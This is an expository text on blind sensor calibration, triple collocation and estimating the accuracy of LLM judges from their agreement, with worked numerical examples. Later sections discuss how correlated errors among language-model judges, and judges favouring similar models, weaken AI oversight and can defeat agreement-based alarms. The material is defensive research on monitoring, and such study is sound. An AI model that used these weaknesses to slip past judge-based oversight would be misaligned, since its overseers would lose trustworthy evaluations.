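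### Three thermometers on a line

Suppose three thermometers are evenly spaced along a wall of the cold store, and the temperature varies linearly along the wall. The middle temperature is then the average of the outer two, so x₁ − 2x₂ + x₃ = 0. The first two thermometers have a gain of 1 and read 2 degrees high. The third has a gain of 2 and an offset of −3.

| Snapshot | True temperatures (°C) | Readings (°C) | Deviations from the mean reading |
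|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4, 5, 6 | 6, 7, 9 | 1, 1, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 9 | −1, 0, 2 |
| 3 | 3, 3, 3 | 5, 5, 3 | 0, −1, −4 |
| Mean | 3, 4, 5 | 5, 6, 7 | |

The corrected deviations must obey the same rule as the temperatures. Snapshot 1 gives α₁ − 2α₂ + 2α₃ = 0, and snapshot 2 gives −α₁ + 2α₃ = 0. Setting α₁ to 1 gives gain corrections of α₂ = 1 and α₃ = 0.5. These values also satisfy the equation from snapshot 3, 2α₂ − 4α₃ = 0. The corrections show, without any reference, that the third thermometer's readings change twice as much as the others' for the same change in temperature.

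However, setting α₁ to 1 was a choice. The corrections (2, 2, 1) satisfy the same equations, as do (0, 0, 0), which turn every deviation into zero. The readings determine only the ratios between the gains. If all three thermometers registered changes as 10 per cent larger than they were, the ratios would still be right, but the corrected temperatures would still vary too much.

The offsets are less well determined. After the gain correction the mean readings are 5, 6 and 3.5 °C, and the rule gives only one equation for the three unknown offsets, β₁ − 2β₂ + β₃ = 3.5. The correct solution is (−2, −2, 1.5), which gives the true means of 3, 4 and 5 °C. But (0, 0, 3.5) also satisfies the equation and leaves every temperature 2 degrees too high. Another solution, (0, −1, 1.5), leaves errors of 2, 1 and 0 degrees, which change steadily along the wall as a real temperature difference would.

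A system might choose the solution with the smallest corrections, about (0.58, −1.17, 0.58). The corrected means would then be 5.6, 4.8 and 4.1 °C. They would satisfy the rule exactly but show the room getting colder towards the end where it actually gets warmer.

In general, the readings determine the offsets except for the part that lies in the signal subspace. That part has r dimensions, so determining it takes at least r known offsets, from sensors whose positions make them independent. Here r is 2. If β₁ and β₂ were both known to be −2, the equation would give β₃ = 1.5, but a second thermometer at the same place as the first would not supply the missing information. Determining the common gain also requires one known gain.

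### When the assumed subspace is wrong

The same readings could have come from accurate thermometers if the third stood beside the door, where temperatures vary more. The deviations (1, 1, 2) and (−1, 0, 2) would then be real. Blind calibration would still halve the third thermometer's readings, and the corrected data would fit the assumed straight line perfectly. As with the shared bias in the cold store, the readings are the same under both explanations.

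A fixed departure from the straight line biases the estimated offsets but not the gains. If a cooling vent always keeps the middle of the wall 1 degree below the average of the ends, subtracting the means removes this difference, so the estimated gains stay correct. But the system will then treat the cold spot as sensor offsets and remove it from the corrected readings.

More snapshots can reveal only some wrong assumptions. Three snapshots from three sensors yield at most two independent deviations, so some set of gain corrections will always fit them. A fourth snapshot can contradict the assumption if the true temperatures vary in a way that no constant corrections could reconcile with it. With noisy readings, no corrections fit exactly, so the system has to test whether the misfit is larger than the noise would explain. This test would not detect the problem with the thermometer by the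 door if temperature swings there always stayed in the same proportion to those elsewhere.

One possible remedy is to learn the subspace instead of assuming it, an option Rajan (2022) notes for unknown subspaces in *On the choice of reference in offset calibration*. But a subspace learned from uncalibrated readings already reflects the sensors' gain errors. In the example, every deviation obeys 2y₁ − 4y₂ + y₃ = 0, and a system that learned this rule would conclude that none of the thermometers needed a gain correction. The rule would still be useful for detecting later changes, because the deviations would stop obeying it if, for example, the third gain drifted from 2 to 2.2.

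Learning a pattern from the readings works better when the sensors start out correct. *On Consensus-Based Distributed Blind Calibration of Sensor Networks* (Stanković, Stanković and colleagues, 2018), a review of the field, mentions a method that requires sensors to be calibrated initially and then tracks their drift. It also lists methods that estimate drift with Kalman filters, sparse Bayesian learning or deep learning, and that place fewer restrictions on the signal subspace. A pattern learned while the sensors were accurate carries that calibration forward, but it becomes misleading if the building or the weather changes enough to alter the pattern.

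### Choosing a reference

If the sensors are close enough together to measure the same thing, all n true values are equal, so the subspace has one dimension. *Colibration*, an early method for such networks, first estimates the relative calibration of pairs of neighbouring sensors. Pairwise comparisons can also be checked against one another. If sensor 2 responds 1.1 times as strongly as sensor 1, and sensor 3 responds 1.2 times as strongly as sensor 2, then sensor 3 should respond 1.32 times as strongly as sensor 1. If a direct comparison gives 1.4 instead, at least one of the estimates is wrong. But these ratios don't show how strongly any sensor should respond.

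Someone therefore has to choose a reference, and the choice can matter more than the calculation. In *Reference-free Calibration in Sensor Networks*, Rajan, van Schaijk and colleagues (2018) placed five carbon dioxide sensors together in an office for a working week. A laboratory had calibrated sensor S2, and S4 was the least accurate. The researchers calibrated the network in four ways and measured how far each result was from S2, in parts per million (ppm).

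| Reference | Mean absolute difference from S2 |
|---|---|
| S2 | 20 to 24 ppm (0 for S2 itself) |
| S4 | 527 ppm |
| None (plain blind calibration with a one-dimensional subspace) | 544 ppm |
| Average corrections of all five sensors | 42 to 46 ppm |

With S4 as the reference, all five sensors agreed on a night-time level of about 1,000 ppm, although the air in an empty office should be close to the atmospheric level of about 410 ppm. The error could not be detected by comparing the sensors with each other, but anyone who knew the atmospheric level could have spotted it. Plain blind calibration produced readings centred on zero, so its error was probably about as large as the average concentration. The method also left the sensors' common gain unknown, which distorted the size of the daily rise and fall.

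The average did much better, but it required assuming that the gain corrections average 1 and the offset corrections average 0. Rajan and colleagues attribute the good result largely to this office having more healthy sensors than poor ones. The procedure also changed the readings of S2, the only sensor with a laboratory calibration, by an average of 42 ppm. An operator who knew that S2 was good would have done better to leave its readings unchanged.

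Rajan compares the two kinds of reference mathematically for sensors that have only offset errors. With N sensors, K readings from each and independent random errors of equal variance σ², the variances of the estimated offsets add up to at least 2σ²(N − 1)/K when one sensor is the reference, and at least half that when the average is. The total is larger with one sensor because that sensor's random error enters every comparison. In simulations with 10 to 100 clocks and 10 to 100 readings, run 500 times for each combination, the total with the average stayed at about half the total with one sensor.

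The halving applies only to random error. With ten thermometers, σ = 0.05 degree and a hundred readings each, the typical error in an estimated offset is about 0.007 degree with a single reference and 0.005 with the average. Both are negligible if the reference is 2 degrees off. Rajan treats the reference's own error separately. With a single reference, the whole network takes on that sensor's unknown offset, while with an average reference it takes on the mean of all the offsets. If the ten offsets are independent, centred on zero and typically 2 degrees in size, their mean is typically about 0.6 degree, but averaging does not reduce an offset that all ten share.

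### Sensors that correct one another

In a large network, sensors may not be able to send all their readings to one computer. Stanković, Stanković and Johansson (2013), in *Distributed Blind Calibration via Output Synchronization in Lossy Sensor Networks*, developed a method in which each sensor communicates only with its neighbours. Sensor i turns its raw reading yᵢ into a corrected reading zᵢ = aᵢyᵢ + bᵢ, starting with aᵢ = 1 and bᵢ = 0. After receiving a neighbour's corrected reading zⱼ, it updates both corrections:

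aᵢ ← aᵢ + δγᵢⱼ(zⱼ − zᵢ)yᵢ

bᵢ ← bᵢ + δγᵢⱼ(zⱼ − zᵢ)

The number δ sets the step size, and γᵢⱼ is the weight that sensor i gives to neighbour j. A sensor with several neighbours adds up the changes. Each update moves a sensor's corrected reading towards those of its neighbours.

Suppose the air is at 4 °C, one thermometer reads 6 and the other 4, and only the offsets need correcting. If each thermometer repeatedly adjusts its reading a quarter of the way towards the other's, the readings become 5.5 and 4.5, then 5.25 and 4.75, and eventually both settle at 5. The network has reached consensus, but both thermometers now read 1 °C too high, including the one that was right at the start. If the inaccurate thermometer moves only an eighth of the way each time while the other still moves a quarter, both end at about 5.33, because a sensor that gives less weight to others has more influence on the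 result.

Stanković and colleagues prove that the sensors' overall gains and offsets all converge to common values if two main conditions hold. The measured quantity must vary, because otherwise a gain error would look like an offset, and messages from at least one sensor must be able to reach all the others, directly or through neighbours. The common values depend on the sensors' original errors, the weights, the signal and the network. The proof does not guarantee that the common gain will be 1 or the common offset 0. The 2018 review acknowledges that perfect calibration is impossible if every sensor has errors and there is no other way to obtain the true signal, so the algorithm aims for equal outputs instead.

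In the review's simulations, the final gains and offsets were close to 1 and 0, respectively. The simulated network had ten sensors, with gains drawn at random around 1 and offsets around 0, each with a standard deviation of 0.3. An equally weighted average of ten such numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.1, so we would expect a nearly correct consensus. The simulations are good evidence that the algorithm produces agreement, but they do not show how accurate the agreed values would be if the sensors shared a fault.

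Random error can ruin even the relative calibration. When Stanković and colleagues added measurement noise to a simulation of the basic algorithm, all the gains slowly fell towards zero. Smaller gains reduce the noise in the corrected readings, and therefore the disagreement that the algorithm is designed to minimise, but sensors that all output the same constant no longer measure the signal. One solution replaces the raw reading yᵢ in the gain update with an earlier reading from the same sensor. The earlier reading still reflects the slowly varying signal, but its random error is unrelated to the current one, so the noise no longer pulls the gains towards zero.

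If one sensor keeps its corrections fixed, the others converge to its gain and offset. This is useful when that sensor is accurate, and the simulated network with one perfect sensor did converge to the right values. But a sensor that can send messages and can no longer receive them also keeps its corrections fixed, and the others would converge to its gain and offset however wrong they were. According to the review, a sensor also gains influence, to a lesser degree, if it receives fewer messages or if its clock prompts it to transmit more often.

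If two fixed sensors have different errors, the network does not reach consensus. The other sensors settle at different values, each typically closer to that of the nearest fixed sensor. This may be more useful than agreement for detecting bias, because the remaining differences show that the two fixed sensors conflict, though not which one is wrong.

### Physical and learned models

These methods are best suited to networks with many overlapping sensors. For a single sensor or a small group, Mishra drops the oversampling requirement and instead models how an event travels through the environment to the sensor and how the sensor measures it. He proposes semi-blind and completely blind versions.

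For example, suppose a microphone measures a steady sound whose energy falls with the square of the distance, and it reads 85 units at 1 metre and 25 at 2 metres. If the microphone has gain g and offset b, and the source has strength S at 1 metre, the readings are gS + b and gS/4 + b. Subtracting the second from the first gives 3gS/4 = 60, so gS = 80 and b = 5. The offset can be found because the sound fades to nothing far away under this model, so any constant part of the readings must come from the microphone. The gain cannot be separated from the source strength, because a gain of 2 and a source of 40 fit the readings as well as a gain of 1 and a source of 80.

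The calibration now depends on the distance law as it previously depended on the known subspace, and an error in the law has similar consequences. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues give a general formula in which the rate of decay varies with the sensor. If we assumed that the energy in a narrow corridor falls in proportion to distance, the same two readings would give gS = 120 and b = −35. Both models fit the two readings exactly, so we would need a reading at a third distance to show that one of them is wrong.

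Learned calibration of low-cost air sensors infers the relation between raw readings and pollutant concentration from data, so nobody has to specify it beforehand. A metal-oxide ozone sensor, for example, outputs an electrical resistance that depends on temperature and humidity as well as ozone. Developers place the sensor beside an accurate instrument and fit a model that converts resistance, temperature and humidity into an ozone concentration. They then move the sensor to another site, where it works without the instrument. The method is not blind, because training needs a reference, but its later accuracy depends on the learned relation still holding. Barcelo-Ordinas and colleagues warn that a regression fitted at one site can produce large errors at another with different environmental conditions.

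A similar problem arises in a self-driving car that combines a camera with a lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. Combining their readings requires the lidar's position and angle relative to the camera, and vibration can change both. A program can estimate them during driving by projecting the lidar's points onto the image and adjusting the alignment until sudden changes in distance line up with the visible edges of objects. This method relies on the assumption that both sensors detect the same edges, rather than on a subspace. The assumption fails where a shadow or a painted line creates a visible edge without a change in distance.

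The scene also has to be varied enough. An angular error of half a degree shifts a point 50 metres away by about 44 centimetres, whereas an error of 5 centimetres in the lidar's position shifts it by only 5 centimetres. On an open road with only distant objects, the program may therefore estimate the angle well and the position badly. Nearby objects would help with the position, just as varied snapshots help separate the thermometers' gains.

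If the bar that holds both sensors bends half a degree to the left, the sensors stay aligned with each other. All the edges still coincide, but the car will place an obstacle 50 metres ahead about 44 centimetres to one side of its true position. A neural network trained to correct misalignment may not avoid such errors. Developers can train one by taking recordings from a calibrated car, rotating the lidar data by known amounts and teaching the network to undo the rotation. If the original calibration was wrong by half a degree, the network learns to restore that error.

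## Estimating errors by comparing three or more sources

Blind calibration corrects gains and offsets, but combining several sources well also requires estimating how reliable each one is. Reliability here means the size of the random errors for sources that return numbers, and the error rate for sources that return labels, such as a panel of language models grading answers. Three sources are enough to estimate either without known true values, provided that their errors are unrelated.

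### Triple collocation

*Evaluating two methods of estimating error variances using simulated data sets* (Rieckh and Anthes, 2018) traces the idea back at least to a 1974 method for comparing atomic clocks. In 1998 Ad Stoffelen published a closely related method, triple collocation, named for bringing together three measurements of the same place and time. He used it to assess ocean winds from buoys, a weather model and a scatterometer, a satellite radar that infers wind from the echo off the sea.

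Suppose that three sources measure the same changing quantity and that source i returns yᵢ = x + eᵢ. Subtracting one reading from another removes the true value, so

(y₁ − y₂)(y₁ − y₃) = (e₁ − e₂)(e₁ − e₃) = e₁² − e₁e₂ − e₁e₃ + e₂e₃

If the errors are zero on average and uncorrelated, the last three terms average out to zero over many sets of readings. This leaves the average of e₁², which is source 1's error variance, σ₁². Swapping the source numbers gives σ₂² and σ₃².

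An equivalent calculation uses the mean squared differences between pairs. Suppose these are 5 for sources 1 and 2, 6 for sources 1 and 3, and 3 for sources 2 and 3. Because the variances of uncorrelated errors add, σ₁² is (5 + 6 − 3)/2 = 4. The same method gives σ₂² = 1 and σ₃² = 2.

With only the first two sources, a mean squared difference of 5 could mean error variances of 4 and 1, of 1 and 4, or any other pair that adds up to 5. Vogelzang and Stoffelen note in *Triple collocation* (2012) that people who compare two sources often assume one is perfect and attribute the whole difference to the other. Rieckh and Anthes tested a method that estimates errors from two sources by multiplying the readings themselves instead of their differences. But then the true value does not cancel out, and because it is typically about ten times as large as the errors, chance correlations between the two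 can swamp the result. In their simulations, this method was less accurate than the three-source method.

Even with three sources, the estimate is noisy. Zwieback, Scipal and colleagues (2012), in *Structural and statistical properties of the collocation technique for error characterization*, derive its variance after N sets of readings, which for normally distributed errors is

(2σ₁⁴ + σ₁²σ₂² + σ₁²σ₃² + σ₂²σ₃²)/N

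If all three error variances are 1, this comes to 5/N, so 500 sets of readings give σ₁² to within about 10 per cent. With known true values, 200 would be enough. The last term does not depend on source 1, so the method estimates the error variance of a very good source badly when the other two are poor. If σ₁² is 0.01 and the others are 1, the estimate from 500 sets is typically off by about 0.045, more than four times the true variance, and will often be negative.

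### Offsets and scales

Fixed offsets change the calculation in a revealing way. If source i has an offset bᵢ, the average product becomes

σ₁² + (b₁ − b₂)(b₁ − b₃)

An offset of 2 in source 1 alone correctly adds 4 to source 1's estimate and nothing to the others. If sources 1 and 2 both have an offset of 2, their estimates do not change, and source 3's estimate rises by 4 even though it is the only source without an offset. If all three have this offset, as in the cold store, no estimate changes.

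Users usually estimate offsets and gains along with the error variances. If yᵢ = gᵢx + bᵢ + eᵢ and the errors are uncorrelated, the covariance of sources 1 and 2 is C₁₂ = g₁g₂V, where V is the variance of the true signal, and the other pairs follow the same pattern. Dividing C₂₃ by C₁₃ gives g₂/g₁, and dividing it by C₁₂ gives g₃/g₁. These are only ratios, so the user has to choose a reference. If source 1 is the reference, with g₁ = 1 and b₁ = 0, then g₂ = C₂₃/C₁₃ and b₂ = M₂ − g₂M₁, where M₁ and M₂ are the average readings. Zwieback and colleagues explain that the reference sets the zero point and units for the other sources. Any offset or scale error in the reference passes to the other two, as with the office carbon dioxide sensors.

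Balasubramaniam and Ruf (2025), in *The Impact on Triple/N-Way Collocation-Based Validation of Remote Sensing Products*, simulated wind sensors with known errors to measure how flaws in the reference affect the error estimates. When the reference's scale was 20 per cent off, the estimated errors of all three sources were also about 20 per cent off. An offset or extra random error in the reference made almost no difference to the estimates of random error.

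The share of source 1's variance that comes from the true signal is C₁₂C₁₃/(C₁₁C₂₃), where C₁₁ is the variance of source 1's readings. Every gain cancels, so the share does not depend on the reference. A system can therefore rank its sources by this share before anyone decides which one has the right zero or scale.

Vogelzang and Stoffelen list the assumptions behind these estimates. The relation between readings and truth must be linear, the reference must be free of bias, and the random errors must have constant variance and be unrelated to the signal and to one another. Real instruments violate several of these assumptions. For example, satellite measurements of wind from reflected navigation signals get noisier as the wind rises. The most dangerous assumption is that the errors are unrelated to one another, because related errors can reverse the ranking of the sources.

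### When two sources share an error

Suppose sources 1 and 2 each have an error variance of 4, of which 3 comes from a shared error. Source 3 is independent and has an error variance of 2, so it is the best of the three. The shared error cancels when the system subtracts source 2 from source 1, which leaves a mean squared difference of 1 + 1 = 2. The mean squared difference between source 3 and each of the others is 4 + 2 = 6.

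| Source | Actual error variance | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | (2 + 6 − 6)/2 = 1 |
| 2 | 4 | (2 + 6 − 6)/2 = 1 |
| 3 | 2 | (6 + 6 − 2)/2 = 5 |

The best source now looks like the worst. In general, a covariance c between the errors of two sources lowers the estimated error variance of both by c and raises the third source's by c.

The estimates do more damage if the system acts on them. Weather forecasters, for instance, commonly weight each source in inverse proportion to its error variance. Here that would give source 3 only 9 per cent of the weight. The estimates would imply an error variance of 0.45 for the combined value, but the true variance would be 2.9, higher than that of source 3 alone.

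Correlated errors sometimes produce a negative variance estimate, which is impossible for a true variance. If source 2 had a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1.5 with source 1, its estimated variance would be −0.5. Rieckh and Anthes produced such cases with 1,460 simulated humidity profiles in which they controlled the correlation. But small samples also produce negative estimates, and every estimate in the table is positive and looks reasonable.

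Two sources can appear to share an error when both correctly record detail that the third misses. For example, buoys and satellite scatterometers both pick up small gusts that a coarse weather model smooths away. Those gusts count as an error shared by the buoy and the satellite when measured against the model's smoothed wind. Vogelzang and Stoffelen handle this by estimating the variance of the fine detail separately and subtracting it, which requires knowledge from outside the comparison.

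Zwieback and colleagues prove that comparing sources can never fully reveal which errors they share, however many sources are added. With M sources, there are M error variances and M(M − 1)/2 error covariances to find. Because the true value is unknown, the system can use only differences between sources, which supply M(M − 1)/2 independent equations. Three sources give three equations for six unknowns, and ten give 45 equations for 55. The shortfall is always M, so it grows as sources are added. Standard triple collocation removes the shortfall by setting all three error covariances to zero.

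Five sensors measuring the same quantity will give identical readings if they are all perfect, but also if they all have large, perfectly correlated errors. A user can't tell from the readings which is the case. With more than three sources, a user can allow some of the errors to be correlated, but must decide in advance which ones are not, which requires knowing how the instruments work.

Sources that work on different physical principles may still have correlated errors. Balasubramaniam and Ruf compared wind speeds from three satellite instruments that work on different principles and a weather reanalysis (a model's reconstruction of past weather), using about 2 million matched measurements. The satellites' errors appeared correlated, possibly because developers tuned the software that converts signals into wind speeds against the same reference data. However, they calculated each error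 as a difference from the reanalysis, so any mistake in the reanalysis appears in all the differences and makes them look correlated. This weakens the evidence, and the correlations did change when they used one of the satellites as the reference instead.

### Judges' accuracy from their agreement

The same reasoning works for labels. Suppose three judges each decide whether answers are right or wrong. Let each vote v and the true label t be +1 for right and −1 for wrong. Then v = st, where s is +1 if the judge is correct and −1 if not. Multiplying two judges' votes gives s₁s₂t² = s₁s₂, so the true label cancels, as the true temperature did.

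A judge with accuracy p has an average s of a = 2p − 1. If the judges' errors are independent, the average product of two judges' votes is the product of their a's. Accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 give a's of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, and therefore average products of 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. (These equal the correlations between the votes when the two labels are equally common.) The system can observe these averages without knowing a single correct answer, since they correspond to the judges agreeing on 74, 66 and 62 per cent of items. It can then work backwards:

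a₁² = (0.48 × 0.32)/0.24 = 0.64

so a₁ is 0.8 and the first judge's accuracy is 0.9. This is the same formula, C₁₂C₁₃/C₂₃, that isolates the signal in triple collocation.

However, a₁ could also be −0.8. Accuracies of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 produce the same agreement, because judges who are usually wrong agree with one another as often as judges who are usually right. Choosing between the two solutions requires knowing or assuming that at least one particular judge, or most of them, does better than chance. That assumption is normally safe for a whole test, but less safe for a set of trick questions, on which good judges may do worse than chance.

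The calculation also assumes that each judge is equally accurate on both labels. Dawid and Skene's (1979) method drops this assumption and estimates a full table of error rates for each judge. It starts with a guess at the true labels, calculates each judge's error rates from that guess, uses those rates to improve the guess, and repeats until the estimates settle. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025), in *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts And Its Role In AI Safety*, credits Dawid and Skene with the first treatment of the problem, which concerned doctors whose decisions nobody could check against the truth.

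Platanios and colleagues (2014) worked with equations for the agreement rates themselves. For two judges and two labels,

agreement rate = 1 − e₁ − e₂ + 2e₁₂

where e₁ and e₂ are the judges' error rates and e₁₂ is how often both are wrong at once. This is true whether or not the errors are independent. Independence comes in only when the user replaces e₁₂ with e₁e₂. Without that step, M judges give M(M − 1)/2 agreement rates for M error rates and M(M − 1)/2 joint rates, which is the same shortfall of M that Zwieback and colleagues found for numbers.

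The spectral methods of Parisi and colleagues (2014) make better use of large panels. If the judges err independently, the covariances between all pairs of judges form a table in which each entry is the product of two numbers, one for each judge in the pair. The leading eigenvector of this table (the single list of numbers that best reproduces it) ranks the judges by accuracy. With fifteen judges, the ranking draws on 105 pairs, so chance affects it less than it would a calculation from three judges. Chance still matters a great deal if the judges are weak. When answers are coded as +1 or −1, the product of two judges' answers has an expected value of only 0.01 if each judge is 55 per cent accurate, and the random variation in its average over ten thousand items is also about 0.01.

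Shared errors distort the estimates here in the same way as in triple collocation. Suppose judges 1 and 2 are each right on 70 per cent of items but agree with each other on 90 per cent, because they usually make the same mistakes. Judge 3 is independent and right on 90 per cent. The average products are 0.8 for the pair of judges 1 and 2 and 0.32 for each of the other pairs. The formula then estimates an accuracy of about 95 per cent for judges 1 and 2 and about 68 per cent for judge 3.

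With four judges, independence is partly testable because six average products must fit four accuracies. For example, the product for judges 1 and 2 times the product for judges 3 and 4 should equal the product for 1 and 3 times the product for 2 and 4. Two judges who copy each other would break this rule. But suppose all four judges draw on a common answer to each item, which a misleading web page makes wrong on 20 per cent of items, and each judge departs from it independently. The rule still holds exactly, but the method estimates how often each judge matches the common answer. A judge that matches it 90 per cent of the time is right on only 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 74 per cent of items.

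### Alarms that do not assume independence

Another approach uses the judges' votes only to rule out possible accuracies, not to estimate them. If two judges disagree about one item, they can't both be perfect, however their errors are related. If they disagree on 10 per cent of items with two possible labels, at least one of them is wrong on at least 5 per cent. Corrada-Emmanuel (2025) uses this logic in *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* to build an alarm for language models that grade other models.

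The user sets a minimum accuracy that every judge must reach on every label. A program then goes through all possible answer keys, described by how many items have each correct label, and checks whether every judge could have met that minimum given their votes. If no key allows it, the alarm goes off.

Corrada-Emmanuel demonstrates this on 25 comparisons from MT-Bench, a benchmark in which judges choose the better of two chatbot answers, A or B, or call a tie. One grader was the majority view of the benchmark's authors, who voted 5 times for A, 10 times for B and 10 times for a tie. The other was GPT-4, with totals of 4, 18 and 3. (The captions and vote totals in *No-Knowledge Alarms* have the two graders the wrong way round. The follow-up paper lists the votes item by item and corrects this.)

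Suppose the user requires each grader to be at least 70 per cent accurate on each label. GPT-4 chose A only 4 times, so it can meet that requirement on A only if the answer key contains at most 5 A's. The authors chose B 10 times, which allows at most 14 B's, and GPT-4's 3 ties allow at most 4 ties. These limits add up to 23 items, but the test has 25, so at least one grader must fall short on at least one label. In the benchmark's human expert votes, the majority preferred A in four comparisons, and the authors chose A in only one of them.

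Corrada-Emmanuel makes the stronger claim that the alarm would go off at a requirement of 50 per cent, or even 46 per cent in the follow-up, but this appears to be a mistake. An answer key with 6 A's, 15 B's and 4 ties allows both graders to be at least two-thirds right on every label. The authors could have labelled 5 of the A's, 10 of the B's and all the ties correctly, and GPT-4 could have done so for 4 of the A's, all the B's and 3 of the ties. This key also fits the counts of each pair of votes from the two graders. The alarm therefore goes off only for requirements above two-thirds.

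When the alarm goes off, at least one judge has certainly failed the requirement, as long as the test has a correct key. If the test has no right answers, the fault may lie with the test instead. The alarm does not identify which judge is at fault, and it misses many failures. If two judges give identical votes, a key that matches those votes makes both of them perfect, so no requirement can trigger the alarm. Corrada-Emmanuel acknowledges that it does not go off when all the judges agree on a wrong answer. Correlated errors make the alarm less likely to go off, but they never cause a false alarm, which is its advantage over the method of Dawid and Skene.

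### How often language models make the same mistakes

Whether any of these methods suits a panel of language models depends on how closely the models' errors are related. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this on two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on one leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent expected from random choice. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this extra agreement may arise because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest, but that would still violate the assumption in the methods above that errors are independent given the correct answer.

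Models shared more errors when they came from the same company or were built on the same base architecture. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. A Google model and a model from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, so a system using both would effectively have had only one source.

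Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90 per cent of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions by chance alone, so raw agreement exaggerates their similarity. The measure is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement)

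which is 0 for independent models and 1 for identical ones. Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities that the models assign to each option, and they count two different wrong answers as a disagreement. Across 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even between models from different developers.

They also found that models acting as judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them. For instance, a large Qwen model marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct but only 67 per cent of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on the same questions in multiple-choice form (51 against 41 per cent). According to Kim and colleagues, this happens because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same answer itself.

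Several studies from 2026 convert the correlation between judges' errors into an effective number of judges. If the average correlation is ρ, the average of n judges varies as much as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones, by the formula for correlated readings in the cold store. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, an unlimited number of judges would be equivalent to only 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, compared with more than 99.9 per cent expected for nine independent judges of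 similar accuracy.

Kohli treated the majority answer from 100 human annotators as correct, on questions where people often disagree. Some of the shared "errors" may therefore be defensible readings that most annotators did not choose. This is very unlikely to explain the whole effect, because a test on pairwise preferences that used different reference labels gave an effective number of 2.0.

Newer models are more accurate, but their errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better. Each was right on 91 to 93 per cent of the pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they erred together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five small open-weight models, which anyone can download, had an error correlation of only 0.21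 and provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent judges. Leading models from different providers shared about as many errors as models from the same provider. Pairing a leading model with a small one lowered the correlation to 0.07.

A panel can still be useful when its members make correlated errors. *SynthAVE* (2026) describes a system for labelling products in online shops that uses 21 judge configurations. The paper estimates their effective number at only 2.6, but the panel still outperformed every individual judge. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), by contrast, a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90 per cent. At least one model had the right answer on 98 per cent of questions, but the models that failed a question usually chose the same wrong option.

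### What this does to the estimates

In an example based on figures from Hossain and colleagues, three judges are each right on 92 per cent of items, and their errors have a correlation of 0.56. Any two of them agree on about 93.5 per cent of items. The agreement method attributes all this agreement to accuracy and estimates that each judge is right on about 97 per cent, so it understates their error rate by more than half.

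Small models share few errors with large ones, so replacing two of the large models with small ones that are right on 66 per cent of items may reduce shared errors. The small models still share some errors with each other, at a correlation of about 0.20.

| Panel | Actual accuracy | Estimate from agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Three leading models | 92, 92, 92% | 97, 97, 97% |
| One leading model, two small ones | 92, 66, 66% | 79, 77, 77% |

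In the second panel, a gap of 26 percentage points almost disappears. The leading model is marked down for disagreeing with two weak judges that agree with each other, much as source 3 was in triple collocation. A modest correlation is enough to cause this because the small models are only slightly better than chance, so their shared errors account for most of their agreement.

More elaborate methods did little better. Kohli compared the accuracy of real panels with the accuracy that independent judges would have achieved. Dawid and Skene's method and votes weighted by accuracy closed at most 11 per cent of the gap, even when Kohli gave them access to the correct answers.

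All these studies could measure error correlation only because they had the correct answers. A system with only the votes cannot distinguish independent, accurate judges from less accurate judges who share their mistakes. Hossain and colleagues suggest using a small set of trusted examples to find the shared mistakes, and a later section explains how large that set must be.

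## Checks that change the input in a known way

The methods described so far compare readings without disturbing what they measure. An AI system that can move a sensor or choose a tool's inputs can also test for bias by changing the input in a known way. It may not know the true value, but it may know how that value changes when the sensor turns or the input doubles. A bias often changes differently or not at all.

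### Turning an instrument round

Suppose a digital level on a shelf reads 0.7 degrees. The shelf may slope by 0.7 degrees, or it may be flat and the level may read 0.7 too high. Someone turns the level end for end on the same spot, and it now reads −0.3. If s is the slope and b the bias, then

s + b = 0.7

−s + b = −0.3

Adding the equations gives b = 0.2, and subtracting them gives s = 0.5. This doesn't require a surface already known to be flat, but it does assume that turning the level reverses the slope it measures and leaves its bias unchanged. Unlike the temperature and the shared bias in the cold store, the slope and the bias can be separated because the slope has opposite signs in the two readings.

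The assumption fails if, for example, the level warms in someone's hand and its bias rises to 0.3 before the second reading. That reading is then −0.2, and the calculation gives a bias of 0.25 and a slope of 0.45. Turning the level back would expose the change, because it would then read 0.8 instead of 0.7. A gain error is harder to notice. A level that exaggerates every slope by 10 per cent would read 0.75 and −0.35, which gives the right bias but a slope of 0.55.

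Metrologists call this method reversal. *Self-Calibration*, by Evans, Hocken and Estler, surveys it along with other ways to measure the shape of parts without an externally calibrated object. The University of Arizona's *Absolute Measurements* (2016) applies it to a spherical optical surface. An interferometer uses light waves to compare such a surface with a reference surface, so flaws in the reference look like flaws in the surface under test. Combining three measurements, one before a half turn, one after it, and one with a flat mirror at the focus, separates the flaws of the two surfaces. A single measurement gave 0.121 wavelengths between the highest and lowest points. After the separation, the figure was 0.081 for the surface under test and 0.084 for the reference, so the two were about equally uneven.

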